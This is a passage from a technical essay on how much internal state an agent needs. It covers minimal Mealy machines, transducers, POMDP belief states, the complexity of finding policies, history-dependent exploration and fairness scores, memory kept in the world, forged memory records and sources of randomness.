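A machine with exactly that many states can be built by using the residual behaviours themselves as the states. The machine starts in $\beta$. On input $s$ in state $\rho$, it outputs $\rho(s)$ and moves to $\rho_s$, the residual behaviour of $\rho$ after $s$. By induction it is in state $\beta_w$ after reading $w$, so it responds to the next input $s$ with $\beta_w(s) = \beta(ws)$, as required. *Foundations of Digital Circuits* (2025) uses the same construction to turn a function on streams of signals into a minimal Mealy machine.

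In *Well-Pointed Coalgebras*, Adámek, Milius and colleagues (2013) trace the theorem for Mealy machines to Eilenberg. They call a machine minimal if it can reach all of its states and no two states respond identically to all future inputs. They show that the finite minimal machine is unique, so any other machine with the same behaviour and number of states is a copy of it with its states relabelled.

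Any finite machine can be reduced to the minimal machine by discarding the states it never enters and merging those that respond alike. *On the Finiteness Problem for Automaton (Semi)groups* (2011) describes the merging as a series of increasingly fine groupings. The first grouping puts states with the same decision function together. Each later grouping splits any group in which some input sends two members to different groups, and the process stops when no group splits.

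In the agent that acts on every third alarm, states 0 and 1 (for 0 and 1 ignored alarms) share a decision function, so they start in one group and state 2 starts in another. But an alarm moves the agent from state 0 to state 1, and from state 1 to state 2. Because states 1 and 2 are in different groups, states 0 and 1 must also be separated. The agent therefore needs all three states.

### An even count, a long delay and an unbounded count

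Suppose an agent acts when the number of alarms so far, including any at the current tick, is even, and waits when it is odd.

| Alarms before this tick | Quiet | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Even | act | wait |
| Odd | wait | act |

The agent's future responses depend only on whether the number of alarms so far is even or odd. Its response to a single quiet tick differs between the two cases, so there are exactly two residual behaviours. The agent therefore needs two states, or one bit, however long it runs.

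This one bit depends on every alarm since the beginning, so how far back an agent's actions depend on its inputs is a poor guide to how much it must store. An agent that acts exactly when there was an alarm ten ticks ago needs far more memory, even though each of its actions depends on only one past input. It has to store the last ten inputs, and any two different strings of ten inputs lead to different actions within the next ten ticks, so it has $2^{10} = 1024$ residual behaviours.

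For some behaviours no finite number of states is enough. Suppose an agent waits during alarms, then acts once per quiet tick until it has acted as many times as there were alarms. Assume a machine with $k$ states does this, and run it afresh $k+1$ times, with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $k$ alarms. There are more runs than states, so two runs, with different numbers of alarms $m$ and $n$, must leave the machine in the same state. If only quiet ticks follow, it will act the same number of times in both runs, but it was supposed to act $m$ times in one and $n$ in the other.

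The argument works only if the number of alarms has no limit. If there are never more than a million, 1,000,001 states are enough, and 20 bits can encode them.

*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, a post from the Dovetail Research Fellowship, describes another behaviour that no finite machine can produce. The agent outputs 1 when the number of 1s it has seen is a perfect square, and 0 otherwise. After $n^2$ ones, the next square is $2n+1$ ones away, so the residual behaviour is different for each $n$.

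The post's main theorem is about functions that map whole strings of observations to whole strings of actions. A finite machine can implement such a function under three conditions: the function returns one action per observation, later observations never change earlier actions, and there are finitely many residual behaviours. The second condition excludes functions that an agent acting in real time can't follow, however much memory it has. For example, if a function returns all 0s for an observation string of even length and all 1s for one of odd length, the right first action depends on when the string will end.

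The post blurs this distinction in one proof. It considers a rule that the actions after $n$ ticks must be $n-1$ zeros followed by a one. For any particular $n$, some finite machine produces the right string, but no single machine does so for every $n$. The post attributes this to a lack of memory, but unlimited memory wouldn't help. The rule requires "1" after one tick and "01" after two, so an agent would have to change its first action after taking it.

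### What a finite test can establish

In practice nobody observes a complete behaviour. Suppose an examiner can restart the third-alarm agent as often as they like. They give it different histories, follow each history with the same few continuations, and record the agent's response to the last alarm.

| History | After one more alarm | After two more alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | wait | wait |
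| One alarm | wait | act |
| Two alarms | act | wait |

The three rows all differ, so the three histories have different residual behaviours and the agent has at least three states. Four short experiments would be enough to fill in the table, since some entries share the same string of alarms.

No finite test can, on its own, give an upper bound on the number of states an agent has. An agent could behave like the third-alarm agent for a million ticks and then do something else. The examiner also needs outside information, such as a limit on the size of the agent's hardware. If two machines have at most $k$ states each and their behaviours differ, then some input string of length at most $2k-1$ makes them behave differently. With two possible inputs and at most ten states, testing all $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ strings of length 19 would identify the behaviour completely.

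Even an agent's complete behaviour determines only the minimum amount of internal state it must have. A thermostat might record every temperature in a file that it never reads. It would then have a vast number of physical configurations but still only two residual behaviours, and nobody could discover the file from the thermostat's actions.

### Transducers: behaviour without named states

If an agent acts at random, a residual behaviour has to consist of probabilities. It can also depend on past actions, because an action can be evidence about what the agent will do next. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, describe such behaviour with objects they call *transducers*. A transducer $\pi$ is a pair

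$$\pi = (P_\pi, T_\pi),$$

where $P_\pi$ is a probability distribution over actions and $T_\pi$ is a function that returns another transducer. At each step the agent draws an action $a$ from $P_\pi$ and then receives an input $s$. From then on, its behaviour is the new transducer $T_\pi(s, a)$.

For example, take an agent that acts if the number of alarms before the present tick is even, and otherwise waits. One can describe it with two transducers, $E$ and $O$:

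- $E$ acts with probability 1. It returns $E$ after a quiet tick and $O$ after an alarm.
- $O$ waits with probability 1. It returns $O$ after a quiet tick and $E$ after an alarm.

$E$ and $O$ are complete behaviours, although they look like the two states of a machine. If somebody built the agent with fifty redundant states, its transducer would still be $E$.

The definition explains transducers in terms of transducers. McGregor and colleagues justify this apparent circularity by *coinduction*, a method of defining infinite objects by what they produce at each step. They also prove that a transducer is equivalent to a consistent family of probabilities for action strings given input strings, in which no action depends on later inputs. Moving to the next transducer then amounts to conditioning these probabilities on the latest input and action, as in Bayes' rule, so $T_\pi(s, a)$ is the residual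 behaviour.

Anyone building an agent has to give it enough internal states for its task. McGregor and colleagues construct a task with $n$ possible inputs and $n+1$ possible actions. The agent must start with a special action and then repeat the previous input at every later step. A machine with $n+1$ states can eventually succeed with probability 1, using one state for the special action and one for each input it may have to repeat. With only $n$ states, the machine lacks a state for either the special action or one of the inputs, so it has some chance of failing permanently.

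Counting transducers gives the least number of states only for machines that McGregor and colleagues call *unifilar*. In these, the present state, input and action together determine the next state. If the machine also changes state at random, the count can go badly wrong. Suppose a machine starts in a "fresh" state, in which it always waits. At each tick it moves to a "primed" state with probability 1/2. Once primed, it stays primed and acts with probability 1/2 at each tick. After it has waited $n$ times in a row from the start, the probability that it is primed is $n/(n+1)$, so the probability that it acts next is

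$$\frac{n}{2(n+1)}, \quad \text{that is, } 0, \tfrac{1}{4}, \tfrac{1}{3}, \tfrac{3}{8}, \ldots$$

Each number of waits gives a different transducer, so there are infinitely many, though the machine has only two states. An observer has to count the waits to make the best possible predictions, even though the machine keeps no count. McGregor and colleagues convert such machines to unifilar ones by replacing their states with probability distributions over states, which represent what an observer knows.

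### Memory as a gap in what an observer can see

One could argue from that machine that its memory belongs to the observer. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, took a similar view in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things. According to *The Black Box*, an online summary of one of its chapters, Ashby treats memory as a name for what an observer cannot see, not as a thing that a dog, for instance, has. He also defines size relative to an observer, calling a system "very large" if a particular observer, with particular resources, can't fully observe, control or predict it.

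One of his exercises, about a haunted house, can illustrate the point about memory. The house has two ghostly noises, Singing and Laughter, and the owner can play the organ or burn incense. The Singing stays on or off from one minute to the next, unless the organ was playing without Laughter in the previous minute, in which case it switches. The Laughter does what the Singing did a minute earlier if incense was burning then, and the opposite if not.

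Someone who hears both noises can predict the next minute from the present one. Suppose a visitor can hear the Singing but not the Laughter. On two occasions the visitor plays the organ during the Singing, but the Singing continues on one occasion and stops on the other. The visitor can explain the difference only by considering whether there was Singing and whether incense was burning a minute earlier. They might well conclude that the Singing has a memory, whereas the owner, who also hears the Laughter, can explain the difference without assuming one.

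Ashby is right that whether a system seems to have memory depends on what the observer can see, as with the thermostat and its heater's switch. Different observers may therefore find different amounts of memory, but by the minimal-state theorem, all observers who see the same inputs and outputs must find the same minimum. If the organ and incense are the inputs and the Singing is the output, the house has four residual behaviours, one for each combination of Singing and Laughter. The visitor can hear one of these two bits and has to supply the other. They may call it Laughter, or a record of the previous minute, or something else, but they can't always predict the Singing without it.

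Behaviour doesn't show, though, whether the bit is inside the agent or in some part of the world that the observer has left out. An agent that keeps notes on a hidden sheet of paper behaves just like one that remembers the same information.

### Robust policies and lookup tables

Counting an agent's states also reveals little about how the agent organises them. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* asks when agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like structure, which it provisionally takes to be a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. Lookup tables are a difficulty because, over a limited run, a large enough table of histories and actions can match any policy without planning. The post suggests excluding such tables by limiting the length of a policy's description, or by requiring the policy to perform well in more environments than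 a finite table can cover.

Another result from the Dovetail fellowship develops the second idea, in a framework inspired by a theorem about world models. The framework uses a growing sequence of finite environments, each containing all the states and goals of the one before. A policy receives the goal, the starting state and the history so far, encoded as a string. A finite automaton reads the string, and the policy takes the action attached to the state where the automaton stops. The policy's performance in the $n$th environment, $V_n$, is the sum of its success probabilities over all pairs of a goal and a starting state. The policy's *robustness* is how fast $V_n$ grows with $n$, ignoring constant factors.

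Good performance in one environment can't exclude lookup tables, because in any finite environment some finite table comes as close as one likes to the best possible performance. But a table has finitely many entries, and returns a default action $d$ for everything else. Each entry mentions one goal and one starting state, so only some finite number $k$ of these pairs appear in the table. For every other pair, the policy takes action $d$ at every step. Since each pair contributes at most 1 to the sum,

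$$V_n(\text{table}) \leq k + V_n(\text{always } d).$$

Suppose the $n$th environment has $n^2$ pairs and always taking the default action succeeds for $n$ of them. A table that covers 1000 pairs might succeed for all 100 pairs when $n = 10$, but for at most 1100 of the 10,000 pairs when $n = 100$. A policy that succeeds for half of the pairs succeeds for fewer than the table in the smaller environment (50 against 100) but more in the larger one (5000 against at most 1100).

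A policy that is more robust than every policy that always takes the same action can't be a lookup table, meaning a default action with a finite list of exceptions. It must therefore take each of at least two actions in response to infinitely many strings. An automaton with finitely many states can handle infinitely many strings only by revisiting states, so there must be a cycle on the way to each of the two actions. The researchers conclude that the automaton contains at least two distinct cycles.

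This last step isn't quite right if a cycle means a loop of states. An automaton that alternates between "wait" and "act", whatever it reads, gives each action for infinitely many strings, but it has only one loop, which passes through both states. The argument does establish that the automaton has at least one of the three forms that the researchers illustrate:

- two absorbing states, which the automaton never leaves once it has entered them;
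- a loop through more than one state;
- a state that can lead back to itself but that the automaton can also leave.

Without any of these, every sufficiently long string would end in the same absorbing state, and the automaton would be a lookup table.

The researchers say that loops are far from enough to call a policy an agent, and point only vaguely towards agent structure. They also note that in some environments a constant action may be very robust, so the bound excludes little. They hope to extend the result to more powerful machines than finite automata, and to find assumptions about the environment that would force a policy to contain something like a world model, a search process or a representation of values.

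The loops don't show that a policy has memory in the sense of a Mealy machine. One of the researchers' examples is an automaton that takes one action if the string ends in 0 and another if it ends in 1. It has two states with loops, because this kind of automaton attaches its actions to states. If the last symbol is the agent's latest observation, a Mealy machine needs only one state to do the same thing.

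## What an agent gains from internal state

The robot with the sticky doors gains nothing by remembering which door stuck last. It always sees which room it is in, and its goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards that each depend on one state and one action. Memory helps when an agent sees only part of the state, or when its score depends on the whole run.

### A sign at the entrance of a maze

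Researchers often test memory in a T-shaped maze. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits the maze to Bakker (2001), and gives 4 points for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one. Suppose a cart starts at the foot of the T, where a sign points to the arm that holds a prize. The prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The cart rolls forward one cell per tick and reaches the junction at tick 10. Its controller has two commands, "left" and "right", which have no effect before the junction.

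The world state consists of the positions of the cart and the prize. The controller gets one of four observations: a sign pointing left, a sign pointing right, corridor, or junction. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) gives a formal version of the maze with four equivalent observations. The junction looks the same wherever the prize is, so the controller can't see the prize's location when it needs to know it. This is *partial observability*, which is usually modelled with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. A POMDP adds to an ordinary decision process a rule for the probability of each observation in each state.

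A *memoryless policy* applies one fixed rule, possibly a random one, to the current observation. If it turns left at the junction with probability $p$, it finds the prize with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A clock doesn't help, because the cart reaches the junction at tick 10 whichever way the sign pointed. (It would help if the cart had a brake. A cart that waited for one tick whenever the sign pointed right would arrive at tick 10 or tick 11, and could read the answer off the clock.)

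With one bit of internal state, the controller succeeds every time. It stores the direction of the sign at tick 0, keeps the bit unchanged in the corridor, and issues the stored direction at the junction. Ignoring discounting, it earns 4 points, while no memoryless policy has an expected score above 1.95. One bit is enough however long the corridor is. A controller that kept its latest observations instead would have to store eleven of them here.

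### Belief states

If the signs are sometimes wrong, the controller has to weigh them. The *belief state* $b_t$ gives the probability of each world state, given everything the agent has observed and done up to time $t$. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, write out the standard update, which is Bayes' rule. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

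$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} b(s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_{s''} P(o \mid s'') \sum_{s} b(s)\, P(s'' \mid s, a)}.$$

The inner sum gives the predicted probability of each new world state. Multiplying by the factor in front adjusts this prediction for the new observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the sign at the entrance points left and is correct 80% of the time. The agent's belief that the prize is on the left then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. On the next tick, somebody moves the prize to the other arm with probability 0.1. The agent then passes a second sign, which points right and is correct 70% of the time.

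- Prediction: the prize is on the left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and on the right with probability 0.26.
- Correction: the second sign points right with probability 0.3 if the prize is on the left and 0.7 if it is on the right. The products are 0.74 × 0.3 = 0.222 and 0.26 × 0.7 = 0.182.
- Division by their sum: 0.222 / 0.404 ≈ 0.55.

If nothing else happens, the cart should still turn left, but only just.

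The agent can now forget both signs and keep the number 0.55. Its belief has the same two useful properties as the belief in *Designer's Approach*, the set of notes on control problems. The agent can compute its next belief from the current one, the action and the new observation, so it needs no older information. It can also use the belief to calculate the expected reward of any action, $\sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a)$. If two histories lead to the same belief, any plan for the remaining ticks therefore has the same expected reward after either history. Working backwards from the last decision shows that the best action depends only on the belief and the number of ticks left. This assumes that the agent knows the transition and observation probabilities, and that its goal is still an expected sum of rewards.

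A belief often takes more memory than the task needs. But when the sign at the entrance is always correct and nobody moves the prize, the agent is certain after tick 0 that the prize is on the left or certain that it is on the right, so its belief again takes only one bit.

### Controllers with a fixed amount of memory

A belief can also require too much memory to store exactly. Suppose a prize stays in one place and a long corridor has many signs pointing towards it, each correct 80% of the time. The agent's belief depends on how many more signs have pointed left than right, and each additional left sign multiplies the odds that the prize is on the left by 4. This difference can keep growing as long as the signs continue, so no finite number of internal states can track it exactly.

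A *finite-state controller*, the bounded alternative, is a Mealy machine that reads observations instead of world states. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) defines it as a function from an observation and a memory state to an action and a new memory state, with the number of memory states fixed in advance. In the corridor of unreliable signs, a controller with seven states could track a lead of up to three in either direction and ignore anything beyond that. A designer may well accept that limit, because a lead of three already means odds of 64 to 1.

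As with the thermostat, the number of candidates grows quickly with memory. The cart has 16 deterministic memoryless policies but 65,536 deterministic controllers with one bit. Still, some problems need very little memory. Lusena and colleagues mention that one bit is enough for an optimal policy in McCallum's maze, a well-known test problem.

In an ordinary decision process with discounting, some optimal policy uses the same decision function at every tick. *Designer's Approach* shows that this can fail for a memoryless agent, which acts on the current observation alone, even over an infinite horizon. For example, a machine might pay a blind agent only when it presses two buttons alternately. Without a clock or memory, the agent can only press the same button forever or choose at random, and both are worse than alternating.

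According to the notes, the usual backward calculation doesn't apply to a forgetful agent, because it evaluates a decision using what the agent will know at the next step and assumes that this includes everything the agent knows now. The solution in the notes is to plan as a designer who picks all the decision functions before the run starts. The designer sees no observations, but can calculate how each choice of function changes the probabilities of the states, and can plan backwards over those probabilities. With two possible observations, two actions and ten ticks, the designer has about a million deterministic time-dependent policies to consider, compared with $2^{2046}$ if policies could use the whole sequence of observations.

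### How hard it is to find the best policy

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the input. NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Each class includes the one before it, but nobody has proved that any two of them differ. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

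Lusena and colleagues collect results on whether the best policy of a given kind has an expected total reward above zero. The input is a POMDP written out as tables, and the run has as many steps as there are states. For memoryless policies the question is NP-complete, whether or not rewards can be negative. For time-dependent policies it is NP-complete if rewards can be negative, even when the agent sees nothing at all. For policies that may use the whole history it is PSPACE-complete, again with negative rewards allowed. (If no reward is negative, the time-dependent and history-dependent versions become easy.)

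The proof for memoryless policies starts from a logical formula made of clauses, such as "$x$ or not-$y$ or $z$", and the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The agent works through the clauses one variable at a time. It observes the current variable but not the current clause, and its action assigns the variable a value. A memoryless deterministic policy has to give $x$ the same value every time, so it can earn the reward for certain only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. An agent that remembered its place could make $x$ true in one clause and false in the next, so it would succeed even when no assignment satisfies the formula.

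Settling for a good policy instead of the best one doesn't help in general. Lusena and colleagues prove that, for any fraction $\varepsilon$ below 1 and rewards that are never negative, a polynomial-time algorithm can always get within that fraction of the best memoryless or time-dependent policy only if P = NP. For history-dependent policies, approximating even the value in polynomial time requires P = PSPACE. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a memoryless policy that does at least as well as the average one. They also cite a result from Madani and colleagues that, with an infinite horizon, no algorithm of any speed can approximate the best time-dependent policy. These are worst-case results, and Lusena and colleagues say that existing algorithms do well on many instances.

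Results about memoryless policies also apply to agents with a fixed amount of memory, because a finite-state controller is a memoryless policy for a larger process whose state includes the memory.

Bovy and colleagues (October 2026) study an agent that doesn't know which of $n$ environments it is in and is scored by its expected reward in the worst of them. The environments share their states, actions and observations, and the horizon is finite. Some of these problems are complete for $\exists\mathbb{R}$, a complexity class between NP and PSPACE. A typical problem in this class is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

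| The policy may use | One POMDP | Worst of several environments |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation and clock | NP-complete | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete |
| The same plus bounded memory | NP-complete | $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete in general |
| Whole history | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

In a single POMDP, some deterministic time-dependent policy is at least as good as any randomised one, so an algorithm can guess and check it. With several environments, the agent may need to randomise, and without memory it has to do so separately at each tick. The probability of a sequence of actions is then the product of the probabilities at each tick, which produces the polynomials. The result holds even if the agent always sees the state and only the environment is unknown.

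The entry for bounded memory has an exception when the agent is blind and has at least $n$ memory states. The problem then drops back to NP-complete, because an optimal policy needs to choose at random among at most $n$ fixed sequences of actions, and the memory can hold the number of the chosen sequence. If the agent is only guaranteed at least $\alpha n$ memory states, for any fixed rational $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, the problem is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete. More memory can therefore make planning easier. For agents that do observe something, $n$ memory states aren't enough for this benefit, because the observations may use them up. Whether some larger number would be enough is an open question.

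### Scores that depend on the whole run

Memory can also help an agent that sees everything. Put the robot back in its three rooms, with doors that always open. It starts in one of the side rooms at random, goes to the hall, and then enters a side room again. Its task is to spread its visits evenly over the rooms within this one run. The measure is *entropy*,

$$H = -\sum_s d(s) \log_2 d(s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the fraction of the run's ticks that the robot spends in room $s$.

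If the robot crosses to the other side, it spends a third of the ticks in each room and the entropy is 1.58 bits. If it returns to where it started, the entropy is 0.92 bits. In the hall it sees its exact state, but that state doesn't include the room it came from, and the clock always shows tick 1. Any policy that uses only the room and the clock therefore crosses half the time and averages 1.25 bits. The starting room plays the same role here as the sign in the T-maze.

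Averaged over many runs, a robot that tosses a fair coin in the hall spends a third of its time in each room. If the score were the entropy of those averages, the robot would gain nothing from memory, since Derman and Strauch's result implies that random choices can replace history without changing the averages. Mutti and colleagues argue that previous work on exploration overlooked the need for memory because it used this kind of score, although in practice an agent often gets only one run.

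For the single-run score, *regret* at a given point in a run is how far a policy's expected entropy from that point falls short of the best possible policy's. The paper proves that some deterministic history-dependent policy has zero regret at every point. A policy that uses only the current state and the time step has positive regret wherever every optimal policy of that kind has to randomise. It randomises because the state and time step don't determine which history came before, so it sometimes picks the wrong action for the actual history.

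Mutti and colleagues tested this in two small worlds, each with three states and two actions, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The first, a simplified two-room building, ran for nine steps. In the middle state, the best history-dependent policy always went left if it had come from the right and vice versa, which produced an optimal run every time. The best current-state policy chose at random there, and its runs were often suboptimal. The second world, River Swim, ran for ten steps. Both policies reached the far end equally well, but only the history-dependent one then evened out its visits to the earlier states. The comparison slightly favors memory because the current-state policies could not take the time step into account. Mutti and colleagues say that similar results hold for policies that can, if the environment is random.

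They also prove that finding the best history-dependent policy for this score is NP-hard. One option that takes less computation is to remember only the most recent part of the history. A history of length two is enough in the two-room world, but in River Swim any window shorter than the whole run leaves some regret. Another option is to keep one number per state, multiply them all by a factor between 0 and 1 at each tick, and then add 1 to the current state's number. With a factor of 0.5, a robot that has gone from the left room to the hall holds 0.5 for the left room, 1 for the hall and 0 for the right room, so it can work out where to go next.

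Fairness is a more practical example. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, so a judge who looks only at the end finds the plans equally fair. A judge who records the worse-off country's total so far at the end of each month gets 0, 0, 20,000 and 40,000 for the first plan, and 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 for the second. These add up to scores of 60,000 for the first plan and 100,000 for the second.

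Alamdari and colleagues call fairness judged at the end "long-term fairness" and fairness judged at regular intervals "periodic fairness". "Anytime fairness" is judged after every action, and "bounded fairness" whenever a chosen condition holds, such as when another million doses have been delivered. All four depend on the history, and the current state may not record enough of it to judge fairness. In a simpler example, an agent has 24 doughnuts to give to three children, who eat each one immediately. If the children always stay in the room, the agent can serve them in turn and needs to remember only whose turn it is. If they come and go, it may need to count how many each has had. With a target of eight doughnuts per child, there are at most $9^3 = 729$ combinations of counts.

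### Memory kept in the world

An agent can store its memory in the environment instead of in internal state. Suppose the cart can draw a chalk line along the left or right edge of the maze floor, and can see the line beside it. At the sign it starts a line on the side the sign points to, in the corridor it continues the line, and at the junction it turns towards the line. Each action depends only on what the cart sees at that moment, so the cart has a current-state policy. It always finds the prize because the chalk line records which way the sign pointed.

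An agent's position can sometimes store information that the agent would otherwise have to remember. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a T-maze with a green path and a purple path. If the agent always takes the path that matches the signal at the start, its location later reveals what the signal was. An agent that wanders at random through the same maze has to remember the signal, so the amount of memory an agent needs depends on its policy. The agent's location also fails to reveal the signal if the two paths overlap.

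*Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, builds this into a learning agent by adding a few bits to what the agent observes, along with actions that set and clear them. In one task, a cart must fetch a load and bring it back but can't see whether it is loaded. A single external bit is enough. The cart sets it at the unloading point, clears it at the loading point, and drives in the direction the bit indicates. If setting a bit is a separate action, every change of memory takes a tick. If the cart can write and drive at once, no time is lost, but with $L$ bits the number of actions grows by a factor of $2^L$. We can count the bits as part of the agent or part of the world, as with the thermostat's switch.

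*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) tries to make the idea precise by defining an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. For example, a reader who always folds the corner of a page on stopping, and later finds a folded page, knows that the page was once unfolded. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, one can delete an observation from that history without losing any information about the next observation. The definition is broad enough to include artifacts that don't help the agent reach its goal. In the T-maze, the junction counts as an artifact of the corridor because the cart can't get there any other way, but knowing that it came through the corridor doesn't help the cart find the prize.

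Their experiments use agents that learn to reach a goal on a 13 × 13 grid from small images of the surrounding cells. The images show the shortest path to the goal in one condition and no path in the other. A simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action earned more total reward with the path visible than one with 64 weights earned without it. Martin and colleagues conclude that the agent used the environment as memory. That seems too strong for this comparison, because the path was there from the start and so didn't record anything the agent did. The number of weights also measures how much the agent can learn, not how much it can carry from one tick to the next. A further experiment, in which a path forms during the interaction, is closer to the chalk line.

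### When the world can change the memory

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring consider agents with unlimited computing power whose entire memory the environment can modify. At each step, the environment gives the agent a complete record of its past actions and observations, but this record may be false.

An agent with a deterministic policy can detect some forged records by comparing each recorded action with the one it would have taken. If the cart, which always turns the way the sign points, finds a record of a left-pointing sign followed by a right turn, the record must be false. But a record of a right-pointing sign followed by a right turn passes this test even if the sign pointed left.

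Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can keep altering an agent's record of its actions and observations without the agent noticing. The environment lets the record grow for a while, deletes the latest half of the new entries, alters the last remaining observation, and starts again. The agent never notices because the record only ever contains actions it would have taken. The number of alterations grows in proportion to the length of the run. A reliable clock would expose this particular trick, because the record would be too short for the time that had passed.

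If the agent has a watch, how easily an environment can deceive it depends on its goal. Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that agents that seek reward or accurate predictions settle into predictable behaviour in some environments. Such an environment can compute what the agent would have done and write any number of false records consistent with that behaviour. An agent that seeks knowledge is harder to deceive because no environment can keep predicting its actions, and they argue that an environment can deceive it only finitely many times. They concede that this argument has a gap, because an environment might transform an existing record instead of predicting a new one. Encrypting the record doesn't protect agents in general, because in many environments the agent can't write to its own memory.

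An agent that knows its memory may have been altered can still treat it as evidence. If a prankster moves the cart's chalk line to the other side with probability 0.1, a line on the left means that the prize is on the left with probability 0.9. If the prankster moves it with probability 0.5, the line gives no information, and if he always moves it, the cart should go to the side without the line. The cart can work this out only if it knows how likely the prankster is to move the line. Orseau and Ring's agent knows neither its environment nor how much time has passed. To judge how its present memory came about, it has to know how it acted before, which depended on how it judged its memories then. Orseau and Ring stop this regress by giving equal weight to all action sequences of the same length, but they suspect that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

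## What a random number generator adds to a decision

An agent can also act differently in the same world state because it uses random numbers. The devices that supply these numbers vary, and some are a form of memory.

### Three sources in a locked hall

Suppose the robot is locked in its hall, which has two doors. At each tick it pushes either the left or the right door, neither opens, and the world state never changes. The three controllers below each push the two doors equally often, either in the long run or across many runs.

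The controller with a *pseudo-random generator*, a program whose output merely looks random, stores a number $x$ between 0 and 15, starting from 1. It pushes right if $x$ is at least 8 and left otherwise, then replaces $x$ with the remainder of $5x+3$ after division by 16. The numbers run

$$1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6,$$

and then start again from 1. The pushes are LRRRLRRR RLLLRLLL.

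This controller is a deterministic Mealy machine with 16 internal states, and no smaller machine behaves the same way. The second eight pushes are the reverse of the first eight, so the pattern can't repeat after 8 ticks, or after 4, 2 or 1. Each value of $x$ therefore leads to a different future, so the robot has 16 residual behaviours and needs four bits of memory.

Another controller stores nothing between ticks. At every tick, it reads a fresh, fair draw from a circuit that measures electrical noise. The last controller tosses a fair coin before the run, stores the result, and pushes the corresponding door until the run ends.

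None of the three satisfies $a_t = f(s_t)$, although the remembered coin violates it only between runs. Within one run, that robot looks exactly like one with a fixed decision function. A weaker assumption is that the world state fixes the probabilities of the actions, whatever happened before:

$$P(a_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t) = \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

| Source | Chance of "right", earlier pushes unknown | Chance of "right", earlier pushes known | Residual behaviours |
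|---|---|---|---|
| Generator started at 1 | 0 or 1, depending on the tick | 0 or 1, depending on the tick | 16 |
| Noise circuit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Remembered coin | 1/2 | 0 or 1 after the first push | 3 |

(The remembered coin has a third residual behaviour because its first push is still uncertain.)

Only the noise circuit satisfies the weaker assumption. With the remembered coin, the probabilities are right for each tick taken alone, but the first push reveals all the others. The generator advances once per tick, so anyone who knows its program and the time can predict the next push, and the robot has a time-dependent policy. If $x$ advanced only on visits to the hall in the unlocked building, the action would depend on the number of visits. An observer who doesn't know $x$ may reasonably give each door probability 1/2, but that probability reflects the observer's ignorance.

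### The random number as an input

All three controllers fit the formula

$$a_t = f(s_t, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the number that the source supplies. If $u_t$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a single draw can serve every state at once. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, give an example with three states and three actions, which carries over to the three rooms. The robot is to choose left or right with equal probability in the hall, each of the three commands with probability 1/3 in the left room, and left, right and wait with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 in the right room.

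| Value of $u$ | Hall | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | left | left | left |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | left | right | right |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | right | right | wait |
| 2/3 to 1 | right | wait | wait |

Each row is an ordinary decision function, and $u$ determines which one the robot uses. When $u$ is drawn afresh at each tick, the robot's decision function changes from tick to tick, but these changes carry no information about the past.

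The sources differ in how $u$ changes over time. In the generator, $u_{t+1}$ is a fixed function of $u_t$. In the noise circuit, $u_{t+1}$ is independent of everything earlier. With the remembered coin, $u_0$ is random and $u_{t+1} = u_t$ from then on. If the generator's starting number, called its *seed*, is chosen at random, the generator is more like the coin than the circuit, because one random event selects one of 16 deterministic policies for the whole run.

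Adding $u$ to the state makes the action a function of the state again. With fresh draws that affect nothing but the action, the enlarged state also has the Markov property:

$$P(s', u' \mid s, u, a) = P(s' \mid s, a)\,P(u').$$

*Opportunistic Learning for Markov Decision Systems with Application to Smart Robots* (Neely, 2024) describes a decision problem of nearly this form. A robot moves among 20 cells and can carry one object at a time, which gives 40 basic states. Before acting at each tick, the robot sees a newly drawn random vector that lists the value of the object in each cell. This vector gives the robot useful information about the world, unlike the output of a noise circuit. Including the vector in the state can make the state space infinite, so Neely develops an algorithm whose complexity depends on the 40 basic states and not on the size of the vector.

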